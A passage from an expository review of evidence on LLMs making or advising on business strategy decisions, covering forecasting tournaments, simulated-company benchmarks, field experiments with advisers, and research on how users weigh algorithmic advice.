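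These "hybrid teams" were simulated by averaging the investor's forecasts with Gemini's. The investor never saw Gemini's ranking, so could not question its reasons or change only the cases where the model looked wrong. The teams' failure is evidence against averaging a strong forecaster with a weak one, but not against using a model as an adviser.

The tournament is a good test of prediction alone. Its results count against Felin's claim that a model trained on past cases cannot recognise a promising new venture, although many Kickstarter projects resemble earlier ones. The tournament leaves out the rest of the decision. Nobody had to invest money, and raising funds from the public differs from building a profitable company. Giving everyone the same summary also removed an advantage a real investor might have, such as a long conversation with the founder.

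### Running a company for 500 days

Making a project succeed is harder than predicting which one will. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with no customers and $1 million. The models set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with business customers. They have to infer how satisfied customers are from sales records and complaints on a simulated social network. A programmed competitor keeps raising customers' expectations, partly in response to the company's improvements.

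By July 2026, only three models had finished any run with more money than they started with. In the best of three runs each, Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs, so its average was about $3.8 million if a bankruptcy counts as zero. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies might accept those odds more readily than the retailer's directors, who have only one company.

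A fixed rule that used no LLM ended with $15.8 million, more than any model. It kept prices constant, concentrated on a few groups of customers, and adjusted capacity to recent use. But Chen and colleagues found this rule by trying many settings in the same simulator, much as Sackson and Varanelli corrected their system on the same seven quarters. The result shows that a simple strategy could do very well, but no people played, so it does not show that a human chief executive would have found that strategy at the first attempt.

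Much of the difficulty came from strong competition. The task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers removed the competitor. However, a programmed competitor is more predictable than a real one because it follows the same formula in every run.

In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, September 2026), eight LLM agents competed in the same market for 500 days, each running a company that started with $500,000. They set prices, ordered stock, expanded capacity and paid for research that might take months to produce anything. Each agent could see its rivals' public prices but not their accounts.

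Across 24 results per agent, GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. The other five LLMs lost money and did worse than a fixed rule, which lost $47,000 on average. Here too, the researchers had selected the rule through a separate search of the simulator. Astra and Sol never went bankrupt, but one of the weaker agents went bankrupt in more than a third of its runs.

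Yan and colleagues also measured what each agent did to its competitors. They ran a market with the agent, then ran it again with the fixed rule in the agent's place and everything else the same at the start. The other companies could adapt in both runs. For each agent,

change in the whole market = change in its own company + change in its rivals.

Astra earned $116,000 more than the rule would have earned in its place, and its rivals were $350,000 better off in total. Sol earned $132,000 more, but its rivals were $221,000 worse off. The researchers suggest that Sol may have taken more customers from its competitors, while Astra's competitors may have saved more by cutting their spending than they lost in sales. Few of the effects between particular pairs of companies were stable from run to run.

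The rivals in *CEO Arena* can react, unlike the recorded student companies in Sackson and Varanelli's experiment. But they are all programs, and Portuguese shopkeepers may not respond to a newcomer the way seven LLMs do.

Both simulations also mix strategy with a great deal of routine work. The agents in *CEO Arena* could revise their decisions every seven days, about 70 times in a run, and many of these decisions concerned prices and stock. An agent can recover from a poor price a week later, but the retailer cannot leave a ten-year lease so easily. We cannot tell from an agent's good average over 500 days whether it would have signed that lease.

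### Too cautious or too bold

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on fewer and larger decisions. Its benchmark, too, is called CEO-Bench. A model acts as a chief executive who has to move money between a company's business units, and it receives conflicting advice from four other executives. For example, the finance chief may warn of debts while the marketing chief insists that an opportunity is about to disappear.

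Five models each tried 13 scenarios once. Gemma 4 27B did best, with an average score of 74 out of 100. Most plans followed the rules on how much money could move. The most common fault, in 21 of the 65 attempts, was moving too little. In one scenario, a shock had reduced the market of a company's favourite unit by 35%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan moved only 3% of the company's resources and defended the unit's long-term potential, while Qwen-Plus's plan moved 22% and scored much higher.

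A program produces these scores by comparing each plan with ranges that the designers consider acceptable, so they do not measure profit. The standard for boldness draws on consultants' research linking large shifts of capital to company performance. A cautious plan therefore loses points even if caution would have worked in practice. The researchers tested small or older models and had no human players, so their results are weak evidence of what leading systems could do in 2026. Dai and colleagues tried to avoid one problem of most simulations by allowing several acceptable goals for many of the companies, such as rapid growth or stability.

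In an earlier game, GPT-4o had the opposite fault and pursued growth and profit too aggressively. Between February and July 2024, University of Cambridge researchers had it and 344 people act as chief executives in a simulation of the American car industry. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, players tried to increase their company's market value without losing their job, and each round offered more than 500,000 possible combinations of decisions. GPT-4o outperformed the people on almost every measure. But this strategy made it cope badly with shocks such as the pandemic, and the virtual board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the student players.

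The comparison covered only the two best students and the two best managers, which makes GPT-4o's lead more impressive. The managers, who worked for a South Asian bank, made the same mistake as the model and lost their jobs sooner than the students. Cambridge Judge Business School notes that one researcher's firm had designed the game. A shock in a game tests whether players keep something in reserve, and the designer controls how much that matters by choosing the size of the shock.

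LLMs don't share a single strategic bias that a company could correct for. In Back Bay Battery, the stronger models invested too little in the new technology, while the small ones invested too much when told to focus on it. In the car game, GPT-4o left itself vulnerable. A company would have to test its own system, with its own instructions, on decisions like the one it faces.

The newer tests each include different parts of a strategic decision:

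| Test | Prediction | Commitment over time | Rivals' responses | Choice of goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back Bay Battery, August and December 2025 | A simulated market | Eight years | Price pressure written into the game | Left to the player, though the score has fixed weights |
| Kickstarter tournament, late 2025 | Real fundraising | None | None | Fixed |
| *CEO-Bench*, mid-2026 | A simulated market | 500 days | A programmed competitor | Fixed |
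| *CEO Arena*, September 2026 | A simulated market | 500 days | Seven companies that adapt | Fixed |
| *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, 2026 | No outcome to predict | Up to three rounds | None | Several acceptable answers |

There is better evidence that systems can predict outcomes than that they can choose a course and keep to it. The Kickstarter tournament compared predictions with real outcomes, but the tests that required systems to commit to a course used invented markets. Researchers have paid the least attention to goals, although Hullman's case for human control depends on them.

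### Advice on strategic work

The systems worked alone in all these tests. Experiments in which systems advise people usually involve shorter tasks. The best known took place at Boston Consulting Group in 2023, where Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of 758 consultants access to GPT-4. According to Allen and McDonald's summary, on a range of tasks within the model's abilities, the consultants with GPT-4 improved the quality of their work by more than 40%, completed 12.2% more tasks, and took over 25% less time.

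Another task was a business case outside the model's abilities, in which the consultants had to work out a company's situation from confusing information. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right recommendation. Yet they finished faster, and their written recommendations were rated higher for quality.

This combination is dangerous for a board. If the retailer's expansion manager uses an LLM to write a paper on Portugal, the directors may see a clearer, better-written argument whether or not its conclusion is right. If the company measures the benefit of advice by how much directors like the papers, it will record an improvement even when the conclusion is wrong. Newer models could probably solve the case that GPT-4 failed on, but users will still meet problems that their model handles badly, and fluent answers will make those failures hard to notice.

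Results have been more encouraging for new products. In a later experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, also described by Allen and McDonald, access to GPT-4 raised experts' ratings of product ideas by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the average idea developed with AI would rank above about 64% of those developed without it. The ratings measure how promising the ideas looked rather than how well they sold.

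*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) tested whether using an LLM improves people's forecasts. The 348 participants worked with or without an LLM, and some in each group were under time pressure. Those with an LLM did not make significantly better forecasts. They considered a broader range of factors but thought about them in less depth, and they felt more overloaded with information and less that the decision was their own.

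If about half the participants used an LLM, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations but could have missed a smaller one. The journal received the paper in May 2025, so the participants probably used a weaker model than those that did best on Kickstarter six months later. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an accurate adviser makes its user more accurate.

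Considering more factors may help only if the person can also judge their importance. In an earlier study that Csaszar and colleagues cite, MBA students who took a broader view of ventures were better at predicting which would succeed on Kickstarter, but those students had arrived at the broader view themselves. Someone who receives 15 considerations from an LLM may have no better idea of which ones matter. A forecast with a probability and the main reason for it might be more useful than a conversation that keeps adding considerations.

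The design of the adviser can also change how people use it. Csaszar and colleagues cite research by Camuffo and others, which found that the type of AI system, a structured "copilot" or a general chatbot, affected whether users examined the advice critically or passively delegated the decision. The average effect of "using an LLM" may therefore hide large differences between tools that run on the same model.

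Another risk is that systems give nearly the same advice to everyone. In tests published in the *Harvard Business Review*, models favoured fashionable strategies, a tendency now known as "trendslop". Stoeber and others found that LLMs tend towards strategic conformity, and Dai and colleagues connect the caution of their own models to that research. Both findings support Evans's fear that competing retailers with similar systems would all open shops in the same towns.

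A conventional recommendation can still be right, and comparing recommendations with one another cannot show whether companies lose money by following them. Conformity does harm when the advice stays the same although the circumstances call for something different. The retailer can easily check for this by asking the system twice whether to enter Portugal, describing itself once as a discount chain with plenty of cash and once as an expensive brand deep in debt. Nearly identical answers would suggest that the system gives little weight to the retailer's circumstances, and would tell the directors little about whether to enter Portugal.

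### Advice and replacement on the same decision

None of these experiments compares advised people with a system deciding alone on the same strategic decisions. In Back Bay Battery and the Kickstarter tournament, people and models worked separately. The consulting experiment and Kanis and colleagues compared people who had an LLM with people who did not. Comparing results across the two kinds of study cannot show which arrangement works better, because the studies used different models, tasks and measures of success.

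Duan's programs from the 1990s came closer in design, since EXGAME ran a company in the same game in which ADGAME gave advice. But EXGAME could not make the strategic decisions, so there was no automated strategist to compare with ADGAME's advice at that level. LLMs have removed this obstacle because they can produce a complete strategy for every round, though not necessarily a good one.

Organisations are trying arrangements that place AI between adviser and replacement. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* reports that Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director in October 2025. On a board with six human directors and one such system, the system's vote would be decisive only when the humans split evenly, though its arguments might also change their minds.

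The same article describes an experiment in which researchers at Wharton and INSEAD had human and AI boards discuss the same business case. This comparison can show which board does better alone. To find out whether an organisation should take advice from the system or let it decide, the researchers would also need a human board that sees the AI board's recommendation before voting.

Researchers could easily extend the Kickstarter tournament in this way by showing a new group of managers the model's choice for each pair of projects and letting them accept or reject it. Suppose these managers put 75% of pairs in the right order, against 79% for the model alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 1,700 independent comparisons in each group. The original managers made about 1,040. Comparisons that involve the same project are not independent,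 so the researchers would also need many more than 30 projects.

That experiment would test advice on predictions but not on commitments. Researchers could test advice on commitments with Back Bay Battery, for which they already have results from students and models playing separately. Allen and McDonald ask whether a skilled strategist could guide a model such as GPT-5 away from its neglect of the new technology, or whether the pair would repeat the model's mistakes. Adding a third group, made up of students who play with a model's advice, would begin to answer this.

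## Which users make good use of advice?

Students who played Back Bay Battery with a model's advice would not all use it equally well. Duan and her supervisors met this problem in the 1990s with ADGAME, the expert system that advised players of a business game. *An analysis of users' reactions to an expert advisory system* reports their two experiments on whether people would use such a system at all. When its use was optional, many players were reluctant, especially those the researchers called the "worst" potential users. By this they seem to mean the people who would have played worst without help and so had the most to gain.

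Players also misjudged what the system would do for them. They mistakenly hoped it would save time, and they doubted that it would help them learn or feel more confident in their decisions, although it did improve those decisions. A company that asks its staff whether they want a system may learn little about whether it would help them.

The doubts about learning may be too pessimistic, at least for systems designed for practice. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) reports that students who practised with AI scored 67.6% on a final business plan, compared with 60.5% for a control group (*p* = .047). The control group had only 16 students, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

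Optional use also makes the value of advice hard to measure. Suppose strong players earn £120,000 without help and weak players earn £80,000. If only the strong players consult the system, its users will earn £40,000 more than the others even if the advice is worthless. Researchers can avoid this bias by offering the system to a random half of the players and comparing all those offered it with all those who were not. If the offer raises average profit by £3,000 and 60% of those who receive it use the system, the average effect on users is £3,000/0.6 = £5,000, assuming the offer has no effect on those who ignore it.

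Advice can fail because the user does not consult the system, gives its advice too much or too little weight, or cannot carry it out. ADGAME's reluctant players did not consult the system, so better recommendations would not have helped them. Other users readily consult a system and end up worse off.

### Skill and past performance

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Their businesses included poultry farms, fast-food shops and internet cafés, and the typical owner was 26 and had been running the business for a year. A random half of the owners received an adviser based on GPT-4. They could send it questions on WhatsApp, and it usually replied with three to five suggestions. The other half received a standard business guide, which almost nobody seems to have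 used. The researchers surveyed revenues and profits four times over the following two months.

The adviser had no detectable effect on average. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser lowered the performance of businesses that had been doing badly by nearly 10%, and may have raised the performance of those that had been doing well by more than 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger, with a *p*-value of .007 compared with .07 for the gain in the 2024 draft, which estimated the loss at about 8%.

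About 88% of the weaker owners asked the adviser at least one question, compared with 84% of the stronger owners. The two groups asked about similar subjects and received similar advice, with an average of about two dozen suggestions per owner. But they acted on different suggestions. Without the adviser, 39% of weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and with it the share was about 12 percentage points higher. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their own business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

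Discounts are easy to recommend, but they can be expensive. If a shop buys a kettle for £16 and sells it for £20, it earns £4. After a 10% discount it earns £2, so it has to sell twice as many kettles to make the same profit.

A long list of suggestions also gives a poor judge more chances to choose badly. Suppose an adviser makes 24 suggestions, of which 6 would each earn £400 and 18 would each lose £100, and the owner has time for four. An owner choosing at random would pick one good suggestion and three bad ones on average, for a gain of £100. An owner who picks three good ones and one bad one gains £1,100, and one who picks four bad ones loses £400.

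Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to the owners' judgement. But their results do not fully separate the ability to judge advice from the ability to carry it out. An owner can cut prices immediately but needs money to buy a generator, so some weaker owners may have recognised the better idea and been unable to afford it. The explanation also came from exploratory analysis, and an earlier draft suggested instead that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems.

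A field experiment at Alibaba produced almost the opposite pattern. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of the company's customer-service staff an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of each customer's problem and a solution. Staff could use, change or ignore the draft. On average, the assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but customers were as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days.

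Employees with low ratings before the experiment benefited most. Those in the top fifth received worse ratings once they had the assistant, and more of their customers came back. They were more sceptical of its suggestions than their colleagues and followed them less often, so they probably did not trust it too much. Ni and colleagues think that the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked. Staff handle several chats at once, and when the best employees used the assistant, they spent longer away from the customer's chat and replied more slowly.

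*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a field study of 5,172 customer-support workers. An AI assistant raised their productivity by 15% on average, with the gains mostly among less experienced and less skilled workers.

The kind of task may explain why advice helped weak performers in customer service but hurt them in Kenya. A refund request has a fairly standard answer, so someone with little skill can often use the draft as it stands. The owner of a failing café has to decide which problem to tackle and which of many suggestions suits the business. Otis and colleagues make this argument in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The experiments also differed in country, system and type of worker, so comparing them does not prove the argument. If it is right, a recommended order for kettles would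 help the retailer's weakest buyers, but a chatbot that answers questions about how to increase profits might hurt its weakest shop managers.

### Domain expertise

Professional radiologists gained nothing on average from a very good AI adviser, even though expertise in a field should help people recognise bad advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists through companies that provide diagnoses remotely. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients with an AI system's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Most of the conditions they assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy by the combined opinion of five highly experienced specialists.

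The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists could see the AI's estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to them, but their average accuracy did not improve. It did improve when they had the clinical history, which the AI lacked. The AI's estimates helped when it was confident that a patient did not have a condition, but did harm when it was uncertain or when the radiologist had already been confident that nothing was wrong.

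Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight and treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, so the odds are 1 to 9. The AI gives one patient a 40% chance of having it, or odds of 2 to 3, which are six times as high. A radiologist has noticed the same shadow the AI detected, dismissed it for a good reason, and put the chance at 5%. If the AI's estimate rests on nothing else, the right answer is still 5%. Multiplying the radiologist's odds by six raises the chance to 24%. A radiologist who gives the AI half its proper weight multiplies the odds by √6 instead and gets 11%.

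As in Bennouna's model, too little trust in the AI limits the damage from double counting, but it also leads radiologists to underuse the AI's estimate when the AI has detected something they missed. If the radiologists had only underweighted the AI, its estimates would still have moved them in the right direction, though not far enough. In the researchers' model, the harm comes from ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologists' own.

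Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data on 140 radiologists from this research. Some improved with the AI and others got worse, but neither years of experience, specialising in chest radiology, familiarity with AI tools nor accuracy without the AI predicted which. The AI's errors mattered more, because inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate.

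Yu and colleagues measured radiologists' skill on one set of patients and the benefit of the AI on another. When they used the same patients for both, they found a strong but false relationship in which the weakest radiologists gained most. This happens because low scores are partly bad luck. If half the variation in people's test scores is luck, those who score 10 points below the mean will average only 5 points below it next time, even without help. A company that tests its buyers once without advice and again with it will therefore see its worst buyers improve, even if the advice is useless. The Kenyan results do not have this problem, because they come from comparing weak businesses that had the adviser with weak businesses that did not.

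Other medical studies also give little reason to sort users by seniority. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis on detecting breast cancer, found no significant improvement from AI assistance for junior or senior radiologists. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, junior doctors with AI were still less accurate than senior doctors with AI, after adjusting for the type of scan.

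An organisation that makes many similar decisions can test whether advice helps each user instead of guessing from their CV. The retailer would need about 1,250 orders with advice and 1,250 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a buyer's accuracy from 70% to 75%. If four buyers share its 400,000 orders a year, each handles 2,500 in less than two weeks. A hospital could run a similar test for common conditions if it could reliably check the diagnoses.

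### Confidence in one's own judgement

Overconfidence explains most of the online fact-checkers' mistakes, but not the radiologists'. Alex Moehring, who worked on both experiments, suggested in an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025) that years of reading X-rays had taught the radiologists how much to trust themselves. They had no such experience with the AI and gave it too little weight.

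The fact-checkers therefore needed to see how often their own research led them to a wrong answer, while the radiologists needed to see how often the AI was right. Showing everyone the system's record would not help a buyer much if he agrees that the system is good but wrongly believes that he is better.

Too little confidence also leads to mistakes. Smith School of Business' *Why Humans and AI Assistants* says that people tend to overestimate AI when they lack confidence in themselves or when a complex task strains them. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time in a certain kind of case. A buyer who is right 60% of the time but feels 90% sure will overrule it and lose 20 percentage points of accuracy. A buyer who is right 90% of the time but feels only 70% sure will accept its answer and lose 10. Training both buyers to trust the system more would help only the first.

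Confidence probably affects the other steps too. An overconfident manager may never ask for advice, and a timid one may agree with a recommendation but put off acting on it. The experiments on fact-checkers and radiologists could not detect either problem, because participants saw the advice whether they wanted it or not and did not have to act on their answers.

### Attitudes to algorithms

In 2014, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms are better than people. In 2018 they reported that letting people modify an imperfect algorithm's forecasts, even slightly, reduced this aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues described the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", in which people sometimes follow advice more readily if they think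 it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

A user who abandons a system after its first mistake will not use it for long. If a forecasting system is right 80% of the time, a buyer has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one error in the first ten orders. The buyer may make more errors than the system but judge their own less harshly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) links algorithm aversion to a wish for perfect predictions and a low tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes.

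Later researchers have mostly stopped asking whether people are averse to algorithms in general. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) says that both aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them depend on the context, and that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field. Aversion keeps people from consulting a good system, and appreciation can lead them to accept a bad recommendation even when they know better.

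These attitudes can also change within a single session. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, surveyed 976 managers before and after an online strategy exercise. Compared with managers who worked without AI, those who used GPT-4o became 0.34 points less averse to algorithms on a seven-point scale and 0.37 points more inclined to rely on AI. Managers who were more averse at the start gained less faith in their own plans during the exercise, but experts did not rate their revisions worse. Aversion therefore seems to have affected managers' faith in their plans more than the plans' quality.

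### Pay and fear of blame

Rewarding accuracy may not make people weigh advice more carefully. In the radiologist experiment, Agarwal and colleagues randomly varied whether participants had a financial incentive to be accurate, and this made no significant difference to the results. A bonus may have little effect if people do not know that they are counting the same evidence twice. It should matter more when someone has a reason to prefer the wrong answer, as with the managers who push forecasts up because they take the blame for empty shelves.

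Fear of blame could make people follow a system too often or too seldom. Suppose a manager suffers a penalty *B* for being wrong after overriding the system and a smaller penalty *b* for being wrong after following it. If either the manager's choice or the system's must be right, and the manager's has a probability *q* of being right, overriding is the safer course for the manager only if

*q* > *B*/(*B* + *b*).

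If the penalty for a failed override (*B*) is three times the penalty for following a wrong recommendation (*b*), the manager needs to be more than 75% sure that the recommendation is wrong before overriding it. A manager who is 70% sure will follow a recommendation that is probably wrong. In a company that regards relying on a computer as careless, *b* would be larger than *B*, and managers would reject recommendations that are probably right.

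There is little direct evidence on how much blame matters in practice. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), a researcher interviewed about loan decisions says that accountability rests with the whole decision-making system, not just the algorithm. A lender could apply this by reviewing bad loans the same way whether or not the loan officer followed the recommendation, which would make *B* and *b* equal.

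### When a helpful trait does harm

The same trait can help a user at one step and hurt at another because it rarely affects only good advice. Let *c* be the chance that someone consults a system, *g* the share of its good advice they act on, and *h* the share of its harmful advice they act on. If the good advice is worth *G* in total and the harmful advice would cost *H*, the expected benefit is

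*c*(*gG* − *hH*).

Trust raises *c*, *g* and *h* together. A trusting manager might have *c* = 0.9, *g* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.8, and a wary one *c* = 0.4, *g* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.1. If a system's good advice is worth £100 and its harmful advice would cost £20, the trusting manager gains about £67 and the wary one about £19. If the harmful advice would cost £100, the trusting manager gains £9 and the wary one £16. Managers therefore gain more by trusting a reliable ordering system, but do better to be wary of a chatbot that offers a mixture of good and bad ideas.

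Skill works differently because it can raise *g* and lower *h*. Otis and colleagues think this happened with the stronger Kenyan owners. But skilled people also need advice less and have more to lose if it interrupts them, as at Alibaba.

Only some of these effects come from real organisations:

| User characteristic | Where advice failed or helped | Where researchers observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak performance, open-ended advice | Owners consulted the system but acted on unsuitable advice | Real small businesses in Kenya |
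| Weak performance, routine advice | Staff used the drafts and improved | Alibaba's customer service |
| Strong performance, routine advice | The assistant disrupted the best employees' work | Alibaba's customer service |
| Domain expertise | Radiologists weighed good estimates wrongly | Professionals assessing past patients online |
| Overconfidence | People rejected confident advice that was usually right | Online fact-checking |
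| Reluctance to use a system | Weak players did not consult it | A business game |

The two field experiments measured results that matter to the businesses, though the Kenyan owners reported their own profits. Neither experiment randomly varied confidence, attitudes or incentives, so it is less certain how much these matter in a working organisation.

### Can design make up for the user?

A system might help its users weigh advice by guiding them through a decision instead of just answering questions. Camuffo and colleagues built such a system, called Aristotle, and tested a simplified version with three AI agents. They recruited 976 managers online from the United States and Britain. The managers all learned a method for setting out and testing a theory of how a business will create value, then used it to plan a profitable start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years.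 One group revised its plans without AI, one with GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot, and one with Aristotle as a guided copilot.

Two experts rated every plan before and after revision without knowing which group it came from. The table shows how much more each AI group improved than the group without AI. An asterisk marks differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Managers | Measure | Ordinary chatbot | Guided copilot |
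|---|---|---|---|
| All | Experts' rating (1 to 5) | +0.26* | −0.03 |
| All | Own estimate of success (percentage points) | +1.7 | +3.3* |
| At least ten years in management | Experts' rating | +0.20 | +0.42* |
| At least ten years in management | Own estimate of success | +0.8 | +4.0 |
| With a PhD | Experts' rating | +0.55 | +0.16 |
| With a PhD | Own estimate of success | +4.7* | +8.4* |

The guided copilot made managers more optimistic about their plans without improving the plans on average. It seems to have helped only experienced managers, who were more likely than others to ask it to evaluate or refine their ideas. Managers with PhDs became much more optimistic but did not produce significantly better plans. Among copilot users, 64% sent only one message, compared with 34% of those using the ordinary chatbot. Managers who hand over the whole problem in one message get little benefit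 from a system meant to guide them step by step.

Camuffo and colleagues conclude that experienced managers improved without becoming overconfident. But these managers' confidence in their plans rose by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale (*p* = .012), compared with 0.23 points for all managers who used the copilot. The increase may have been justified, since their plans had improved. There were only 184 experienced managers across the three conditions, and even among them, the results with the copilot and the chatbot are too close to show that the copilot was better.

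Another approach is to make users argue with their adviser. Evans, who wants AI to present conflicting positions, tested this with Lai and others. In *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*, they report randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from versions of GPT-4o with different political leanings. People with an openly partisan assistant performed better, engaged more and showed less bias than those with a neutral one. The benefits were larger when the assistant's leaning opposed the user's.

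But participants underrated the partisan assistants and overrated the neutral ones. This is a serious problem wherever use is optional, because a design that helps people weigh advice can fail if fewer people ask for it. Suppose an opinionated adviser raises accuracy by 6 percentage points for those who use it, but only 40% of staff do, while a neutral one raises accuracy by 4 points and 80% use it. The average gain across all staff is 2.4 points with the opinionated adviser and 3.2 with the neutral one.

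People may accept disagreement more easily from an adviser that shares their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people online, then showed them replies from three AI advisers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave those values as the reason. Another recommended the same option but justified it with a competing value. The third used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option.

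When asked which adviser they would want to consult, participants chose the one that shared their values but opposed their favoured option 40% of the time, the one that matched both 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the option 29% of the time. For the retailer, this suggests that directors who care most about staying independent of the banks might welcome a system that uses that goal to argue against their plan for Portugal. However, Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire about values and did not ask participants what they would do, so some people may have chosen the "opposing" adviser because they agreed with its recommendation.

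When participants chose advisers for new tasks, they no longer preferred that adviser or clearly favored any other. They also became less willing to use any of them as the AI's role grew. They declined all three advisers 12% of the time when the AI would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. These choices were hypothetical and mostly about personal matters, but they suggest that a company should not treat employees' willingness to consult a system as consent to let it decide.

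All three experiments took place online, so it is uncertain whether such designs improve decisions in a working business. For weaker users, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East suggests giving the system more information about the business, adding checklists, and warning users about tactics that reduce profit margins. An adviser given the price a shop paid for its kettles could show that a 10% discount would halve the profit on each one. The Kenyan experiment did not test these changes. One of its researchers, David Holtz, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people who lack the expertise to use AI advice well. A coach could also help an owner carry out the advice, for instance by negotiating with a supplier, but would cost far more than the few dollars per person that Holtz estimates for the AI adviser.
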